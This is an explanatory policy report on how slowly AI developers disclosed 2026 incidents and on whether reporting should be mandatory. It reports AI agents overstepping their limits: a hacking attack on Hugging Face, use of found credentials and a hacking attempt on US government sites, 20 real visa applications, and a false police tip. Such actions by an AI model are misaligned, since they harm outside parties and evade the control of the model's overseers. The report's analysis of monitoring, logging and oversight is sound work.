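The victim announced the break-in four days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility later in July and published its full technical report on August 26, 44 days after the attack ended. The date it told the federal government is not public.

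This incident fit both kinds of report. It was a control incident for OpenAI, which had lost track of what its agents were doing, and a conventional cyber incident for Hugging Face. A system that accepted only one kind of report could have missed half of what happened.

### OpenAI's agents on government websites

The attack led OpenAI to review what its agents had been doing on the internet. On September 25 it disclosed that some had used US government websites in unexpected ways during the summer. One agent found login credentials online and used them to access Census Bureau data that was already public. Others shared public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission on an online forum, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*.

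In a more serious case, Transluce, an outside research lab that evaluates AI systems, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a simple hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reports that Transluce also found odd activity aimed at the Justice Department and at state websites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

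The SEC said it knew of no unauthorised access to private information, and the Education Department said it had found no sign of any effect on its site or databases. These reports suggest that the attempt caused no damage, but they give less assurance that the agencies would detect such attempts. A failed attack can leave little trace, and an outside lab, working from data on the open web, brought this attempt to public attention.

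OpenAI had notified agencies "in recent weeks", which is too vague to show how long it had waited. If the summer activity took place between June and August, the public heard of it 25 to 116 days later. Altman admitted that the company had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked, and said it was dealing with the most severe first. That order is sensible, but it meant that the company alone decided which agencies to notify later.

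Former officials had already warned in August that autonomous agents could unintentionally intrude on government systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*).

### Twenty visa applications

In the third case, Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, which involved no hacking. Agents filed one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

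Anthropic found the applications in late September while reviewing records of its tests. It told the State Department on October 8 and published a report the next day. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) points out that the report did not name the government agencies involved. The State Department supplied the number of applications.

PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 applications to August 2025. That is probably a mistake, because the New York Times, as cited by MeriTalk (2026), reported that all 20 were filed between May and August 2026.

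Anthropic's review began in July with tests in which a model is supposed to attack a simulated system. The company later widened it to cases where a model had permission to use the internet, and found the visa forms there. Starting with the attack tests made sense, since a real break-in is worse than a stray form, but it helps explain why the company didn't find an application from May until late September.

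| | Hugging Face | US government websites | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | July 11–13 | Summer 2026 | One in May, 19 in August |
| Developer's discovery | July 20 | During the review that followed the Hugging Face attack | Late September |
| Notice to US government | No public date | In the weeks before September 25 | October 8 |
| Publication | July 16 by the victim; August 26 for OpenAI's full report | September 25 | October 9 |
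| From event to developer's discovery | 7 to 9 days | Unknown | About 3 to 9 weeks for August; 4 to 5 months for May |
| From event to notice | Unknown | Unknown | 38 to 68 days for August; 130 to 160 days for May |

### Where the time went

In the visa case, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew that anything had happened. The same was true when another of its models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model submitted the tip on July 18. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police nine days after that, on October 7.

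A rule requiring notice on the day of discovery would have eliminated those nine days but not the other 72. To shorten the 72-day period, a company has to keep good records of what its agents do and check them promptly. The October guidance recommends both, including logs that an agent cannot tamper with and traps that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area, but compliance is voluntary.

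Other companies had similar delays. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach of a government health site, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. A security company executive with a commercial interest in the subject wrote the article, but the figures fit the better-documented cases.

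He also points out that the guidance is written for companies that train and test agents, although about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outsider. An outsider can look for strange behaviour only in its own records, and the developer usually holds the evidence of why an agent acted, so prompt notice matters even when the harm is small.

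Members of Congress have tried to find out how well developers were monitoring their models. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Representative Casar's office asked whether anyone had kept and reviewed network logs from the tests behind the earlier break-ins, and complained that the company had not answered when first asked. Anthropic has since given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic itself concluded that Claude had tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet and had been willing to take harmful actions to finish a task.

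The company also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught this behaviour, according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*. That should prevent repeats, but tests without internet access are less like real use.

### The Super Intelligence Force's response

The visa applications were the newly formed Super Intelligence Force's first case. In a statement on October 9, its leaders told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, repair the harm and cooperate with the police. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote. They cited no law requiring companies to comply and no penalty for refusing. They referred to an agreement with the leading developers, apparently the White House Accord, which is voluntary.

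Later events suggest that the demand had no firm legal basis. According to Hindustan Times, the Force's charter directs it to examine whether the law should require companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. The Force would probably not need to study this if companies already had that duty. On October 17, Clayton again said that the Force was considering mandatory reporting.

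Clayton rejected the idea that a company can blame an AI agent for acting on its own. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI products that hack websites. He wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" without holding companies back, and has pointed to the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models for managing risk. Unlike the Force, both can compel the firms they supervise to hand over information.

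Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the Force's 120 days from its first formal meeting, on October 15, which gives a deadline of February 12, 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement on October 4 would make the deadline February 1.

Members divided up the work at that meeting. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Clayton and Cairncross are to lead a group on implementing the Accord. The risk study by the president's science advisers will also cover the control of models, so it could provide evidence on how often agents escape their limits.

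Michael's system will overlap with the October guidance, which directs companies to report to CAISI, the NSA and sometimes CISA. A developer could therefore have to report to four federal recipients with different definitions of what to report. The Force's demand includes jailbreaks, for instance, while the guidance excludes actions that an attacker directs. A single form shared by all the agencies would save developers time during an incident.

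### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can also find out what companies have not volunteered. An FTC official confirmed on September 30 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

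Unlike the Force, the FTC has legal powers to demand documents. But an investigation looks back at what companies did, often over months or years, so it can't replace a same-day warning. A company that reports an incident to the Force is also telling the head of the FTC, Andrew Ferguson, who is one of the Force's vice chairs.

### Whether reporting should be compulsory

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for its May workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, meant to help everyone learn. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated government body. The United States has a good deal of information sharing but almost no AI-specific incident reporting at the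 federal level.

The main argument for a legal duty to report is that a voluntary system penalises companies for being candid. Anthropic searched its records, found the visa applications and reported them, and the Force publicly described the models' use of government systems as "fraudulent". A competitor that never searched would have had nothing to report or explain. A duty on all companies would remove that advantage if it also required them to search their records.

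Hoefer argues that many reports taken together would show which controls fail repeatedly, which safeguards catch the failures, and which alarming test results rarely lead to harm. Government testers could then build tests from real events. For example, since agents crossed from a practice environment to the live internet in 2026, testers could make a practice environment fail and see what the model does next.

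The most practical objection is that officials would receive more reports than they could read. At the rate OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in Astra's simulated coding tasks, a million tasks a day would produce about 630 flags daily. A workable law would have to set a reporting threshold, such as effects on an outside system or a failure of the controls meant to contain the agent, and let companies summarise lesser cases periodically. The choice of threshold would matter a great deal, because the number of incidents depends on what is counted. The TechRadar writer counts more than 80 by his own method, against about 30 in the companies' disclosures.

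Legal exposure is a harder problem. A frank report describes what failed, when engineers knew about it and which safeguards fell short, and Hoefer notes that this would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. Lawyers may therefore advise a company to write as little as possible. Congress could bar the use of a prompt report as evidence against the company that filed it, while leaving regulators free to seek the underlying records. This would protect companies that report honestly without giving them immunity for the incident.

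The third objection is that the reports would together amount to a guide to the leading AI companies' weaknesses, including unfixed flaws. Clayton told CNBC that both commercial and state-sponsored espionage are "realities". He was speaking after the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Asianet Newsable. The government can reduce the risk by first asking only for the time, the systems affected and the steps taken, and leaving working exploits and detailed logs with the company until an investigator needs them.

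The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants disclosure to start before anything goes wrong. It wants companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, October 26, 2026). This would let officials see the kind of internal use that led to the year's incidents, but companies would also have to reveal some of their most valuable research methods.
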